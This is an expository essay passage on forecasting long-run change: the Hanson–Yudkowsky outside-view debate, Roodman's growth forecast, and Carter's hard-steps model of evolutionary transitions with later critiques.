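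He illustrated this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 2008 he was willing to extend it to 2015, but not past the point at which machines replace the human engineers, because its pace presumably depends on how fast those engineers think. His historical example was the origin of life. Nothing in the earlier universe copied itself with occasional errors, so an observer could not have predicted from any trend what the first replicator would lead to.

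Adams had made a similar point a century earlier. He imagined an ape 100,000 years ago studying the surviving record of animal life. The ape would have noted the splendid achievements of instinct and hoped to swim like a fish or soar like a bird, but it would not have wished to become a mathematician.

Hanson rejected the contrast between surface analogies and deep causes, arguing that which features matter depends on the purpose. A hammer's weight and volume are enough to work out how hard it is to carry, but someone judging it as wall art would look at its texture and colour. Likewise, he said, two transitions can differ in almost every respect and still change growth in similar ways. Yudkowsky replied that to call brains, farming, industry and AI all "singularities" is to assume nearly all of Hanson's conclusion from the start.

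Hanson's best answer is that the past transitions already had very different causes. If growth sped up by a similar factor each time, the pattern has held through changes of cause before and may do so again. Yudkowsky later allowed that the outside view works when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. AI arguably meets this condition, because farming differs from brain growth about as much as AI differs from factories.

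That answer would be strong if the speed-ups were known to be similar, but they look similar in only one of Hanson's two models, and changing a single population estimate removes the similarity there too. Yudkowsky's best answer is also a stronger objection to the forecast of speed than to the forecast of some change. All the growth since hunting has depended on human brains of roughly constant ability. If machines took over most of the thinking, the human economy's growth rates would be a poor guide to how fast a machine economy could grow.

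Roodman's forecast shows how much the choice of cases matters. Like Hanson, he took an outside view of much the same history, but he used the growth rate at each size of the economy instead of a few transitions. His median date for infinite output was 2047, whereas Hanson forecast a new exponential mode with a finite growth rate. Roodman wanted to challenge the inside view that long-run world growth will be 2.5% a year or less because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will run out of room to catch up. He recommends comparing the two views informally, rather than replacing the inside view with the outside one.

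Hanson was less confident in his forecast than his prediction interval implies. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if his series of exponentials did not continue, Hanson answered one or two "bits of surprise", which is a probability of between a quarter and a half (each bit halves the probability). That interval, calculated from his three speed-ups, leaves only 5% for everything outside it, because it assumes that the series continues.

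So few and such different cases cannot support a doubling time in weeks, as Yudkowsky argued. But Hanson was right that a causal theory with no record of correct forecasts deserves little confidence, and Yudkowsky could not think of a historical case that had pitted the two methods against each other. *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* suggests listing the events each side uses as evidence, so that others can judge them without first agreeing on a category. Hanson wanted something more systematic, a record of what each style of reasoning had implied on many past questions and which had turned out right.

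### Why early evolution may look evenly paced

Even with a larger sample, the oldest transitions would pose a problem, because if life or complex cells had failed to appear on Earth, nobody would be here to record the failure. The physicist Brandon Carter built a model on this fact in *The Anthropic Principle and Its Implications for Biological Evolution* (1983). He assumed that intelligent observers can arise only after a planet has passed through several hard steps in order, each with an expected waiting time longer than the planet stays habitable. Almost no planets would complete the steps in time, and observers would exist only on those that did.

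Suppose a planet is habitable for a time T and needs n hard steps. Step i has a small constant chance λᵢ of happening per unit of time, once the step before it is complete. The probability density for a wait of length w is

λᵢ · e^(−λᵢ w)

Because the step is hard, λᵢ·T is much smaller than 1, and the exponential factor stays close to 1 throughout the habitable period. The density is therefore almost constant at λᵢ. Multiplying the densities of all the steps gives

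λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λₙ

for any sequence of dates that fits within T. The dates themselves have dropped out, so every possible sequence is equally likely. The result is the same as scattering n points at random over the period and numbering them from left to right.

The n points divide the period into n + 1 gaps, counting the one before the first step and the one after the last. No gap is favoured over any other, so all have the same average length, and together they add up to T. The average gap is therefore

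T / (n + 1)

For the Earth, T is about 5.5 billion years, made up of the 4.5 billion so far and perhaps another billion before the brightening Sun makes the surface too hot. With five hard steps, the average gap is 5.5/6, or about 0.92 billion years. One of the six gaps is the time left after intelligent life appears, so researchers have used the remaining billion years or so to estimate the number of steps. Their estimate is rough because they infer the average gap from only one.

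The difficulty of the steps affects how many planets complete them all, but not the average spacing on those that do. Suppose there are two steps, with expected waits of 50 billion and 5 trillion years. Only about one planet in 17,000 would complete both in 5.5 billion years. On those planets, each step would take about 1.8 billion years on average, although one is a hundred times harder than the other.

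The steps are evenly spaced only on average over many planets, and the gaps on any one planet would be irregular. With five steps, a given gap has a 35% chance of being less than half the average and a 13% chance of being more than twice the average. Uneven gaps on Earth are therefore compatible with the model.

If each hard step were ten times easier than the one before, observers would find the same average gaps as if each were ten times harder. The early gaps would therefore contain almost no information about whether evolution was speeding up. If Modis's milestones on Earth were hard steps, the first three gaps between them would fall in shrinking order by chance one time in six, even though their actual lengths of about 2, 1 and 0.57 billion years look like the start of a regular pattern.

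Carter's argument cannot explain why recent transitions are so close together. If language appeared 300,000 years ago and farming 11,000 years ago, the gap between them is less than a ten-thousandth of T. With five hard steps, the chance that a given gap is shorter than 300,000 years is about 1 in 3,700. Writing and industry each followed after an even shorter gap.

The simplest explanation is that the transitions after language were not hard steps. An easy step takes a typical amount of time, whatever the deadline. It should also happen repeatedly, as farming did when people in several parts of the world took it up independently within a few thousand years of one another. We can therefore learn things about pace from the recent gaps that we can't learn from the ancient ones, and explaining the recent gaps requires causes such as growing populations and accumulated knowledge. But an author's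 choice of events also affects the recent end of a milestone list the most.

Survivorship bias is another reason to drop brain growth from Hanson's sample. Nobody could have counted growth modes without a transition from animal brains to humans, so the fact that it happened is weak evidence of how readily one mode follows another. The size of the speed-up is less affected, since observers could presumably have arisen with a smaller or larger one.

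### Support for hard steps, and an alternative

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) applied a more formal version of Carter's reasoning to the dates of several transitions, including the origin of life, complex cells and intelligence. Using deliberately uninformative assumptions about how likely each transition was, they found that the expected waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They therefore concluded that if intelligent life elsewhere needs similar transitions, it is exceptionally rare.

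Their model also implies that planets around M dwarfs, which are small red stars, are not habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps rises with the nth power of the time available, so with five steps, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long would have 100,000 times the chance. M dwarfs shine far longer than the Sun and are much more common, so if their planets were habitable, observers should usually find themselves orbiting one rather than a yellow star like ours. Astronomers could check this prediction, and discovering life on such planets would count against the model.

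Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledged that some findings would overturn their conclusion, such as evidence that a transition happened more than once, or an explanation of why the transitions took hundreds of millions of years that does not rely on rare luck. Mills and colleagues offered such an explanation in 2025, proposing that there may have been no hard steps. In their account, complex cells, animals and people each became possible only when the environment changed, for instance when the air held enough oxygen. Humans would then have originated at about the time that conditions allowed.

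Supporters of hard steps point out that many of the transitions seem to have happened only once, as extremely improbable events would. Mills and colleagues reply that the transitions could seem unique for other reasons. Other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first success may also have prevented later ones by occupying the available niches or changing the environment. For example, existing microbes would probably eat any new life that arose from simple chemicals today.

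These mechanisms are plausible, but they show only that a step need not have been improbable, not that it was likely. The case is strongest for animals, which need oxygen, and weakest for the origin of life, which nobody has reproduced in a laboratory. Some steps could also have been hard while others were only delayed by the environment. The formula T/(n + 1) would then have to use a shorter period for any step that had to wait for oxygen.

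If Mills and colleagues are right, the gaps between early transitions reflect changes in the oceans and atmosphere, whereas on Carter's account they reflect when a few improbable events happened to occur in the time available. Even together, the two accounts give no reason to extrapolate from these gaps to human technology.

Better dates for when the environment became suitable could help distinguish the two explanations. If a new form of life appeared on several branches of the evolutionary tree soon after conditions first allowed it, the environment probably caused the delay. If conditions had been suitable for a billion years and only one lineage then succeeded, a hard step would be the more natural explanation.
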